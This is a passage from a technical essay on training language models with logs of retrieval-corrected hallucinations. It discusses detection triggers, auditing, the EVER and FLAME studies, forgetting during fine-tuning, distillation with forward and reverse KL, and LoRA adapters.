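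The wording of a question affects which documents a search retrieves. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested older models on multiple-choice questions and found that retrieval reduced errors overall. But it also turned some consistent errors into answers that changed with the wording, largely because paraphrases of the same question retrieved different documents. A system can also change the wording itself. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, describe an assistant for NVIDIA's employees that, when asked about the "RESS planning team", expanded RESS to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services", and the search found nothing useful.

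### What 10,000 answers would leave in the log

This example uses assumed rates to show how these failures enter the training data. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them confabulated. The trigger has a recall of 0.56, so it fires on 1,120 of the confabulated answers. Its precision is 0.85, so it fires about 1,318 times, including about 198 false alarms. After a search, the system gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the first answer was right.

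| Outcome | Answers | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation corrected | 1,008 | Yes |
| Confabulation still wrong after the search | 112 | Yes |
| Right answer kept | 178 | Yes |
| Right answer made wrong | 20 | Yes |
| Confabulation that triggered no search | 880 | No |
| Right answer that triggered no search | 7,802 | No |

The search roughly halves the errors that users see, from 2,000 to 1,012. About 10% of the log entries (132 of 1,318) have a wrong final answer, and nothing in a basic entry distinguishes them from the others. Keeping only the entries in which the search changed the answer removes the 178 right answers that the search left alone, but it keeps all 20 that the search changed from right to wrong. In preference training, these 20 would teach the model to prefer a wrong answer to the right one.

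The 90% success rate matters most here. If the search led to the right answer only 70% of the time, 395 of the 1,318 entries (30%) would be wrong. Three of the four models in Pagadala and colleagues' tests did slightly better than 90%, but only when the researchers supplied the right passages. A system that has to find them itself will do worse on hard questions. The rate probably also differs between the two groups, because the facts a model confabulates are often obscure and so harder to find.

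### The confabulations that nobody logs

The 880 missed confabulations make up about 10% of the 8,682 answers that triggered no search. Experts couldn't count them from the log. By checking every entry, they could calculate precision, since they would find that 1,120 of the 1,318 triggers were justified, but to calculate recall they would also need the number of misses. The log entries would be the same whether there were 100 misses, for a recall of 92%, or 3,000, for a recall of 27%.

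This selection problem also makes it hard to tell whether training worked. If the number of triggered searches falls after fine-tuning, the model may be confabulating less or confabulating more confidently. The second possibility is one way errors can grow over repeated rounds.

Logs that rely on user complaints have the same gap. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes a maintenance assistant on a Bosch production line that had given 10,664 answers by April 2026. Users flagged 529 of these, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, a confirmed error rate of 3.75%. Nobody verified the other 10,135 answers, so the paper rightly treats 96.25% as an upper limit on accuracy. If one in ten of the unflagged answers were wrong, as in the illustration, the true error rate would be about 13%.

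The remedy is to check a random sample of the answers that triggered no search. For a sample of n answers in which a share p is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the auditors check 400 answers and the true share of errors is 10%, they would expect to find about 40 errors, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. They could conclude that the trigger missed between 620 and 1,140 confabulations, which puts its recall between about 50% and 64%. Halving the margin would take 1,600 checks.

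The developer can audit more efficiently by sampling more heavily where errors seem likely, such as just below the threshold, and giving each of those answers less weight in the estimate. But the sample must still include answers with very low uncertainty, because some of them are confident confabulations. The system should also run a search for every audited question. The developer can then see whether a search would have helped, and can add corrections for the missed confabulations to the training data.

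An automatic checker makes an audit cheaper but can distort the result badly. With the error rates of Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure (80.6% detection, 15.8% false alarms), it would flag about 33 of the 40 errors and 57 of the 360 right answers. It would report that 22% of the answers were wrong instead of 10%. If the checker's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them:

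true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.224 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158), or about 10%. But people have to measure the two rates on the system's own answers, because rates measured on altered Wikipedia passages may not apply to them. Auditors should also consult sources other than the pages the system retrieved, or they may repeat its mistakes.

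### Training records from production systems

Developers turned logged failures of NVIDIA's assistant, NVInfo, into fine-tuning data. According to Shukla and colleagues, about 800 employees a week asked NVInfo some 2,000 questions. A router model sends each question to one of seven specialised parts of the system, such as those for company policies or holiday calendars. Another step rewrites the question for the search. The log holds the question and its rewritten version, the retrieval results, the prompts, the response and the time each step took. A user's thumbs-down, rather than an internal signal, triggered a closer look.

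In three months, users gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down, rating only about one question in twenty. The team traced 26 of the 495 complaints to the router. For example, it had sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the holiday calendar instead of the company policies. A language model acting as a judge marked 140 routing decisions as wrong, but only 32 of them were. If the judge's verdicts had not been checked, 108 false corrections would have entered the training data. Company policy also restricted the storage of complete questions and answers, so logging every field in the table may not be possible everywhere.

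The team combined the 32 corrections with 729 other examples, removed duplicates and used 60% of the remaining 685 for training. After fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion parameters routed 96% of the test questions correctly, up from 14%. It matched the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced and took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

This is a clear gain in speed, but weak evidence that the model learned from mistakes. If the team split the examples at random, only about 13 of the 274 test questions came from the corrections. The number of other examples, 729, equals the number of thumbs-up, so they were probably questions the old router had handled well. In that case, the test mainly measured how well the small model copied the large one.

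For the rewriting step, the team found ten errors in 250 complaints and used four of them as patterns for 5,000 synthetic examples. The fine-tuned model scored 77.5% on a held-out part of this synthetic set, compared with 73.8% for the larger model. We can't tell from either result whether NVInfo confabulated less, because the training changed the steps before the answer and more than 90% of the complaints had other causes.

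How much data a log must supply depends on the task. The router needed only about 400 training examples. In Kamoi and colleagues' survey, many of the methods that taught models to give feedback on answers used more than 100,000. At 2,000 questions a week, with 13% triggering a search as in the illustration, NVInfo would take about seven years to log that many.

Staff can supply more detailed records than users do. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system that offers employees two draft replies. While serving the customer, employees record which reply they prefer, whether they used it, whether the retrieved knowledge was relevant and what was missing. A human expert and a language model review these notes before they are used for training. Because employees judge replies as part of their normal work, they can record an error even if no customer complains.

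*Never the Number* (2026) describes a system that used fixed rules to translate users' questions into database queries. Normal operation produced tens of thousands of question–query pairs at no labelling cost. Fine-tuning a model on them took a few hours, though the developers never deployed it. The paper calls the labels correct by construction because each one is the query that ran. The record is therefore accurate, but the query may not have matched what the user meant. A log of retrieval corrections has a similar weakness when the retrieved page is wrong.

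### A memory gated by surprise

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes a small system that connects a doubt signal, retrieval, storage and later consolidation. The system answers questions about text and images using a language model whose weights never change. A separate encoder compares each input with the facts in memory and computes a surprise score, which is near 0 for familiar inputs and near 1 for new ones. The system answers from the stored fact if the score is below 0.35, answers tentatively if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and reports that the input is new and prompts the user to explain it if the score is above 0.65.

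The system stores the user's explanation in a fast memory. When the subject comes up again, it retrieves the fact and instructs the model to follow it, even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. From time to time, a "sleep" phase moves recent facts into a long-term store and empties the fast memory. The fast memory corresponds to the log, and the sleep phase corresponds to fine-tuning. But the evidence comes from the user instead of a web search, and the sleep phase changes only the memory stores, not the language model.

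The surprise score separated facts the system had been taught from those it had not, with an AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's stated confidence. This test is biased towards the surprise score, because "known" means present in the memory that the encoder searches. It does not show that the score would catch a confabulation about something from the model's original training.

To test corrections, Mouchon gave the system three facts, including a height of 4,806 metres for Mont Blanc, where the model would normally answer 4,810 or 4,808. The full system answered all three as taught, with either of two language models. Without the memory, both models got two right and missed the height of Mont Blanc, so the memory improved the answer to only one question. The test also took place in a single session with no sleep phase, so it can show that a retrieved correction overrides the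 model's usual answer, but not that the correction survives consolidation.

In a separate test that did include sleep, Mouchon taught the system fifty facts, ran the sleep phase, which emptied the fast memory, and cleared the conversation. The system then recalled an average of 99.2% of the facts over five runs, while the model without the memory recalled none. This shows that facts can survive the move to the long-term store. Showing the same for corrections would require a test in which the system sleeps after receiving a correction that contradicts an answer the model already gives. Even that test would not show whether fine-tuning can put a correction into the language model's own weights.

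## Training the model to give the corrected answer from memory

The simplest way to use the log is to train the model to answer each question without the retrieved documents. From the Ellersby entry, the developer keeps the question and the corrected answer, "1968", and may also keep the first answer, "1962", as an example of what to avoid. Some logged answers will be wrong, but the main difficulties would arise even if all of them were right.

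### What the training rewards

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one log entry is

L_SFT = −Σ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, y is the corrected answer and yₜ is its t-th token. π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives this token after the question and the earlier tokens of the answer, and Σ sums over all the answer's tokens. If "1968" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The formula does not use the first answer.

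Preference training uses both answers. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the loss

L_DPO = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

The preferred answer y⁺ is the correction, and the rejected answer y⁻ is the model's first answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this training. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the logarithms into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy.

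Before training, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the probability of 1968 from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers that of 1962 from 0.40 to 0.10, the loss falls to 0.59 with β at 0.1. But it falls almost as far, to 0.60, if the probability of 1968 drops from 0.05 to 0.04 while that of 1962 drops from 0.40 to 0.05. The lost probability then goes to other years, so DPO can make the model less likely to answer 1962 without teaching it the correct answer, 1968.

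### Two early studies with opposite results

Two studies trained Llama-2-7B on biographies written or corrected using retrieval. Both tested it on biographies of the same 183 people and scored the results with FActScore, which splits a text into individual claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports.

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) describes a system similar to the Ellersby assistant, except that it checks every sentence instead of waiting for a sign of doubt. After each sentence, the model lists the details that could be wrong, such as dates and jobs, and turns each into a yes/no question. It then searches Google and labels each detail as true, false or without enough information to judge. If any detail fails, the model rewrites the sentence from the evidence and checks it again before continuing. This raised the FActScore of the chat version of Llama-2-7B from 36.8%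 to 76.9%.

They then used DPO to train the model to write such biographies without searching. Each of the 10,000 training pairs contrasted an EVER biography with one of 20 ordinary biographies of the same person, which implies about 500 people. The trained model scored 52.8%, keeping about 40% of the improvement from live correction.

However, much of this gain did not depend on retrieval. In another version of EVER, the model answered the yes/no questions from memory, and training on those corrections reached 47.3%. Retrieval therefore accounts for 5.5 of the 16 points gained. The rest may come from the model learning to leave out claims it would have rejected when checking them.

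*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) started with the pretrained base version of Llama-2-7B. The model wrote ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, then ten more of each using Wikipedia passages. The passages raised its FActScore from 39.1% to 55.4%, so the second set should have been better training material. The table compares the two studies' results, including the average number of right and wrong claims per biography where reported.

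| Training | EVER study | FLAME study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 39.1% (14.4 right, 22.0 wrong) |
| Supervised, on the model's own answers | – | 37.9% (13.4 right, 21.8 wrong) |
| Supervised, on answers written with retrieval | – | 35.7% (13.5 right, 23.7 wrong) |
| DPO, preferring the model's own higher-scoring answers | 45.4% | 41.6% (15.4 right, 20.7 wrong) |
| DPO, preferring answers written with retrieval | 50.2% | 23.5% (12.7 right, 34.9 wrong) |
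| DPO, preferring answers corrected with retrieval | 52.8% | – |

Supervised training on the better biographies made the model slightly worse than training on its own biographies, though the 2.2-point difference would be weak evidence by itself. Preference training did far more damage. The DPO model made 11.2 more wrong claims per biography than the supervised model it started from, and 0.8 fewer right ones. It had learned to write in more detail, like a model with access to Wikipedia, but the added details were false.

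### Possible reasons for the conflict

EVER's results count against the idea that its training worked better than FLAME's because small corrections are easier to learn from. EVER corrects single sentences, whereas FLAME used entirely new biographies, but EVER's model also gained 13.4 points when trained to prefer whole biographies written with retrieval, which is nearly the same training that did so much harm in FLAME. The EVER pairs also didn't isolate the corrected sentences, because the rejected text was a separate biography rather than the uncorrected draft.

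The difference in the models' starting points seems more important than any difference in how familiar the facts were to them. The chat version had already gone through Meta's fine-tuning, and training it to prefer retrieval-written text might have undone some habits that produced false details, of which the plain model had fewer. The facts may also have been more familiar to one model than to the other, but both came from the same pretraining, and neither study sorted its training facts by whether the model already knew them.

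FActScore can also mislead, because a model can raise its score by making fewer claims. Lin and colleagues counted the claims, but Kang, Ni and Yao give no counts for their trained models, so those models' gains could come partly from shorter or vaguer biographies. The two studies used different automatic checkers to decide whether a claim was supported.

The EVER and FLAME studies both tested an older method, in which the model writes ten biographies of each person and learns to prefer those with higher FActScores. Compared with the models before this training, FActScore rose by 8.6 points in the EVER study and 3.7 in the FLAME study. The EVER set-up seems to make improvement look easier, but this difference of about five points is small next to the difference of about 26 points when both studies trained models to prefer answers written with retrieval.

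An overlap between the people used in training and testing could explain more of the conflict, because the model could have memorised their corrected biographies. Lin and colleagues kept the two groups separate. Kang, Ni and Yao do not say whom they trained on, although nothing in their paper suggests an overlap. The conflict remains unresolved, but I would put more weight on the FLAME result because it includes counts of what changed in the text.

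If the people used in training and testing did not overlap, both studies measured how training on some people affects a model's biographies of others, not whether the model remembers a correction. The equivalent test for the Ellersby log would be to ask the model about a different village.

Lin and colleagues used retrieval to score the model's answers rather than to write them. The model is first fine-tuned on its own answers to factual questions and on human answers to the rest. It then writes several answers to each factual question, a checker measures the share of claims in each answer that Wikipedia supports, and DPO trains the model to prefer the best-supported answer to the least supported. With Llama-2-70B, this gave a FActScore of 47.9% on biographies, compared with 42.3% for ordinary training. Wrong claims per biography fell from 35.0 to 28.5, while correct claims rose slightly.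 A judge based on GPT-4 rated the answers about as helpful as those from ordinary training.

This model wrote less about obscure people, such as the actress Marianne McAndrew, and still wrote in detail about well-known ones. The training reduces confabulation by selecting among outputs the model can already produce, so it cannot teach the model that Ellersby closed in 1968 if the model never produces that year.

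### What unfamiliar answers teach

Training a model on true answers can encourage it to give false ones, because it may learn what kind of answer to give without learning the fact. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, say the model learns a "blind guess", which is the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over the unfamiliar examples when used for every question. They propose that a fine-tuned model falls back on this guess when it is later asked an unfamiliar question.

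Suppose the log contains a thousand questions about when small lifeboat stations closed, and the answers are all years between 1945 and 1985. Learning the year for each village is hard for a model with no useful associations for the villages. But the model can lower the loss straight away by giving every year in that range a reasonable probability and everything else almost none. When asked about another village, it then confabulates a plausible post-war year, even though the training data contained no errors.

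Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B twice, varying only the unfamiliar examples. In one run, the answers to these examples were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar examples it was trained on. On familiar questions, both models still tended to predict the correct letter.

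They also used TriviaQA, where they measured each question's familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave wrong answers more often as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. When the researchers gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, abstention no longer depended on familiarity. The MMLU test is clearer evidence, because a model would probably answer unfamiliar trivia wrongly whatever its training.

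This account fits the FLAME result well. The biographies written with Wikipedia contained many details that the model did not know, and after training on them, the model gave similar details about people it knew just as little about. The account does not explain the gains in the EVER study.

It is also a problem for training on the log, because the trigger selects questions on which the model is uncertain. In the earlier illustration, 85% of the log entries came from confabulated answers. A log of corrections would consist mostly of unfamiliar facts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data contains only some, by accident.

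### Learning new facts and forgetting old ones

With enough repetition, a model learns unfamiliar facts. The concern is then whether it retains the facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, using short questions built from Wikipedia, such as "What is the capital of France?"

The researchers first asked the model each question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if every answer was right and unknown if every answer was wrong, and dropped the rest. They trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held out a separate set of known facts to measure forgetting. They defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before training. This definition is narrower than confabulation because it excludes questions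 the model could never answer.

Their main results come from Qwen 2.5, an open model, at 1.5 billion parameters, and they found the same pattern in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters from two families. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Training on known facts alone caused no such decline, so the damage came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

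| Training | New facts learned | Held-out old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new facts, feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | about 91% |

The model in the second row learned nearly 95% of the facts that it had never answered correctly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to remember corrections. But training could also introduce more errors than it fixes. In the illustration with 10,000 answers, 8,000 were initially right. If 15% of those became wrong, that would add 1,200 errors, more than the 1,008 confabulations that the search had corrected. Training on a log of 1,318 entries would probably do less damage than training on 8,000 new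 facts did, but it would also correct the answers to fewer questions, many of which may never come up again.

Mixing familiar questions into the log would not be enough to prevent forgetting, since half of this training set already consisted of known facts.

#### Freezing layers and self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to freeze part of the model. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and seem to store many of the facts. When the researchers froze the feed-forward layers and updated only the attention layers, the model kept its old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. Freezing is therefore useless for teaching the model to remember a corrected answer such as 1968. It could still suit training meant to change behaviour, such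 as when the model searches, because a developer may not want the model to store the facts in those examples.

The other remedy, self-distillation, adds a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the ordinary supervised loss, and λ is the weight of the penalty, here set to 1. To compute L_distill, the researchers trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy. They then continued training on all the facts. At every token, the penalty measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the copy's. The model still learned the new facts almost as well as before, with a final difference below 1.5 points, even though the penalty pulled its predictions toward those of a copy that had not learned them. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak.

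Restricting changes to the weights worked much less well. The researchers tried weight decay, LoRA adapters, and pulling the weights towards their earlier values, and accuracy on the held-out facts was between 78% and 84% with all three. A developer can't assume that a small adapter protects what the model already knows.

The remedies also reduced the loss of accuracy on less artificial data. The researchers fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers that contains facts only incidentally. Ordinary training lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7, and training only the attention layers by 0.9. An automatic judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time and the ordinarily trained model's 50.5% of the time.

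Self-distillation needs questions that the model answers correctly. Kaplan and colleagues selected these using reference answers. A developer without reference answers could train the frozen copy on the answers that triggered no search, but about a tenth of those were wrong in the illustration, so this would reinforce the confabulations that the trigger missed.

#### Why similar names interfere

The remedy works better if we know what causes the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations: the model runs out of capacity to store facts, it learns to answer regardless of the facts it has stored, or learning new facts interferes with old ones about similar things. To distinguish between these, they taught the model up to a million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had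 random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

Training the model on a million invented places with name-like labels lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. Training it on the same number of codes lowered that accuracy by no more than 4 points, although the model learned both sets completely. Limited capacity or a general habit of answering should have affected accuracy in both cases.

In two further sets of 10,000 places, pieces of code replaced one or two parts of each invented name. Forgetting depended on how closely the model's internal representations of the new names resembled those of real cities. Forgetting was 10.3 points for the full names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the two mixtures, and 2.1 for pure codes.

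They explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a vector k, called its key, and training links keys to answers. Learning a new fact about subject j changes the score of a possible answer y for an old subject h by

change in score = η × A(y) × (kⱼ · kₕ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A(y) is how strongly the new fact favours y as an answer, and the dot product kⱼ · kₕ measures the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because their keys overlap. Learning that a random code is in Greece favours Greece just as strongly, but has little effect on the answer for Milan because the keys barely overlap. The theory also predicts that the model forgets an old fact more easily if it scored the right answer only slightly above the next best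 one.

Real log entries are more like the places with name-like labels than the ones labelled with codes. "Ellersby" resembles Whitby or Grimsby, so training the model to answer that Ellersby's lifeboat station closed in 1968 could affect its answers about stations elsewhere on the coast. A log full of one kind of local fact would be riskier to train on than a log with the same number of unrelated facts.

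These results do not refute the "blind guess", because Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of facts the model had known, while Kang, Wallace and colleagues measured its answers about things it had not known. Both effects can occur in the same training run, and self-distillation has been shown to help only with the loss of known facts. A developer would also need to test the model on questions it could not answer either before or after training.

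### Using the model with the page as a teacher

The Ellersby model already answers correctly when the museum page is in its input. The developer could use the model with the page as a teacher, and train the model without the page to match the teacher's predictions. This would provide more information than the answer "1968" alone, because the teacher gives a probability for every possible token.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the answer itself, and the developer compares the student's predictions with the teacher's at each token. The student therefore learns from the situations its own writing leads to, including its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, October 2026) found that the usual form of this method is poor at teaching facts because of how it measures the difference between the two sets of predictions.

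The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions comes in two forms. If T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and S(v) the student's, they are

forward KL = Σ T(v) ln(T(v)/S(v))

reverse KL = Σ S(v) ln(S(v)/T(v))

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large whenever the student assigns low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight instead, so it depends mainly on tokens that are already likely under the student.

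This calculation for the Ellersby question again treats each year as one token and assumes that the student assigns almost no probability to 1968. Training adjusts the score that determines each token's probability. Under forward KL, the push on token v's score is T(v) − S(v). Under reverse KL, it is S(v) × (R − ln(S(v)/T(v))), where R is the current reverse KL.

| Year | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
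|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0.001 | 0.96 | +0.96 | +0.01 |
| 1962 | 0.400 | 0.01 | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| 1958 | 0.200 | 0.01 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
| 1971 | 0.200 | 0.01 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
| 1949 | 0.199 | 0.01 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Forward KL pushes the student strongly towards 1968, the correct answer. Reverse KL pushes down 1962, the student's most likely answer, but pushes the other wrong years up about five times as hard as 1968. The reverse KL penalty is large, yet it gives the student little guidance towards an answer it almost never produces. Learning only from the model's own samples has a similar weakness, because 1968 was not among the five answers that the assistant drew.

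#### Tests on invented and real facts

To separate facts from skills, Tang and Yang built an artificial task. A "fact" was a table that assigned a random digit to each pair of digits, so a model had to memorise the entries. The skill was to combine several lookups in a branching calculation. They gave some teacher models additional tables and others the skill, then distilled each teacher into a student model that had neither. They repeated this with four open models of up to 7 billion parameters.

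With reverse KL, students learned the skill well. They solved an average of 79.1% of calculations whose structure had not appeared in training, against 0.7% for a control group whose teacher was given no extra information. But they answered only 13.1% of single lookups in the new tables correctly. Drawing 32 answers and counting a success if any was right raised this only to 15.7%, so the correct entry was usually not among the students' next most likely answers either.

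Switching from reverse to forward KL raised the score on new lookups from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The scores were almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text used to compare their predictions. ToDi, which mixes forward and reverse KL for each token, scored higher still on Qwen3-4B, at 64.3%, but two other mixed methods scored below 14%.

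They also ran a test with 809 questions about real facts that became public in 2026. Their student, based on Qwen3-4B, initially answered 11.3% correctly, while a teacher fine-tuned on the answers reached 84.6%. Distillation with reverse KL on the same questions lowered the student's score slightly, to 9.6%. A similar experiment with competition mathematics raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%. The gains from forward KL were measured on the artificial tables, so it is unknown how much it would help with the real questions.

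At least one method, SDFT, is an exception to the general finding. Tang and Yang cite this other 2026 method as a case in which a student did learn facts through on-policy distillation from a teacher that had additional information in its input, much like the teacher in the museum page example. One possible reason is that a teacher of this kind stays closer to the student than a separately trained one does, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

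The simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, may therefore be the better choice for developers here. It is a form of forward KL in which the teacher gives the logged answer a probability of 1. This is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, in which the model learned 94.6% of the new facts. Their self-distillation penalty is also a forward KL, but it has the opposite purpose, since its teacher is a copy of the model that lacks the new fact and is used to preserve the old ones.

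In Qwen3-4B, learning the facts in the tables mainly changed the weights in the last layers, while learning the skill of combining lookups mainly changed those in the early and middle layers. The two sets of changes were in almost unrelated directions. Together with the effect of freezing layers, this suggests that a developer might be able to train recall and behaviour separately without one undoing the other.

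### Corrections in the model's own words

If text from outside the model's knowledge causes the problem, having the model write the corrections itself might help. Two 2026 studies relevant to this idea used LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open vision-language model that answers questions about pictures and often describes objects that are not in them.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaVA on descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much better model. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88.9 and the original LLaVA 85.9. The fine-tuned versions all scored lower than the original, and the score fell further as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 descriptions. The descriptions mentioned small details that LLaVA could not reliably see, such as a computer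 mouse beside a laptop. LLaVA learned to mention such details and invented them, for example a mirror above a fireplace. The FLAME biographies showed the same pattern.

*Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared two sources of corrections. For the first, object detectors and other vision models listed the errors in LLaVA's descriptions, and LLaVA used the list to rewrite its text, removing the errors and adding details it had left out. For the second, GPT-4V, a stronger model from OpenAI, produced the corrected descriptions. Each source provided 5,200 pairs for DPO.

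Before training, 51.4% of LLaVA's descriptions mentioned at least one object that was not in the picture. That share fell to 38.4% after training on GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.2% after training on LLaVA's own. On a second test, AMBER, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 32.5% to 31.7% with GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.6% with LLaVA's own.

Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. They compared the probability LLaVA assigned to each correction with the probability it assigned to its original description. GPT-4V's corrections were much less probable than the originals, while LLaVA's own were about equally probable. DPO therefore had to teach LLaVA a new style along with the correction when it used GPT-4V's corrections, but mostly just the correction when it used LLaVA's own.

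But the two sets of corrections may also have differed in accuracy, which could explain some of the advantage. The researchers checked LLaVA's rewritten descriptions with the detectors up to three times and discarded those that still contained errors. They describe no such filter for GPT-4V, whose own descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the image 29% of the time.

The share of real objects that LLaVA mentioned also fell, from 50.5% to 40.8%, so it avoided some errors by describing less. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on MME, a broad test of perception and knowledge, dropped from 1,528 to 1,364.

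Both studies concern pictures, which the model can still see when it answers. A LLaVA model that learns to examine pictures more carefully can do so with any picture. The Ellersby model has no source to consult once the developer removes the museum page, and putting the correction in its own words does not help it find the year.

The FLAME study contains a version of this test for text. The same Llama model wrote biographies with retrieval and from memory, so the wording of the retrieval-written ones should have been fairly natural to it. Training on the retrieval-written ones still increased false claims. For recall, whether the model already holds the fact seems to matter more than whether it wrote the sentence.

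### Which log entries to train on

The additional samples in each log entry can help estimate whether the model already has some knowledge of the corrected answer. If 1968 appears more often than other years among the model's own answers, it probably does. Training would then strengthen an existing answer, much like the method that improved both Llama models by training them to prefer their own better answers. If 1968 is no more common than other years, the entry contains a new fact, and the developer has to expect the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured and limit it with something like self-distillation.

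Five samples are too few to show whether a model partly remembers the right answer. A model that gives the right year a probability of 0.05 will produce it at least once in five attempts only 23% of the time. With 50 samples this rises to 92%, but a model guessing evenly among 40 plausible years also has a 72% chance of producing the right one at least once. The developer therefore has to compare how often each answer occurs, and should leave the retrieved documents out of the prompt when sampling.

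## Training the model to stay with the retrieved evidence

A developer who does not want to store 1968 in the model's weights can leave the museum page in the prompt during training. The supervised loss stays the same, except that the retrieved documents D join the question x in the input:

L = −Σ ln π(yₜ | x, D, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model can now lower the loss by copying the right year from the page, so it does not have to learn anything about Ellersby. This avoids much of the trouble with unfamiliar facts. If the training works, the model learns to use the year on the page instead of the 1962 it would have given from memory, and it might do the same for questions about other villages. However, the system has to search every time, and the model comes to depend more on a search that often failed to return the right page in the tests by Pagadala and colleagues.

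### A small set of added weights

Developers often do this kind of training with LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W′ = W + BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas A and B at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. Training changes only A and B, which together are called an adapter. This saves memory, and the developer can restore the original model by leaving out BA.

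### How AutoRAG-LoRA works

*AutoRAG-LoRA* (Dwivedi and Mishra, 2025) combines a hallucination detector, retrieval and training in one system. A small model first rewrites the user's question, so that "sunlight cause cancer?" becomes "Answer factually: Does sunlight cause cancer?" The system then retrieves ten documents, and Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, answers from them. A separate classifier based on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, uses the answer and the documents to estimate the probability that the answer is hallucinated. The system switches on a rank-8 adapter and trains it only if this probability is above 0.7.

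The classifier's input is only finished text, not Mistral's probabilities or activations, so this trigger is not an internal signal. The paper lists attention entropy and self-evaluation as additional checks, but the trigger depends on the classifier. The system searches for every question, so its detector determines when to train, unlike the one in the Ellersby example, which determines when to search.

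The adapter's loss has three terms:

L_total = L_CE + 0.4 × L_KL + 0.6 × L_contrast

L_CE is the ordinary supervised loss, although Dwivedi and Mishra do not specify which answers serve as its targets. The second term compares the model's predictions with a reference:

L_KL = Σ P_gen ln(P_gen / P_ret)

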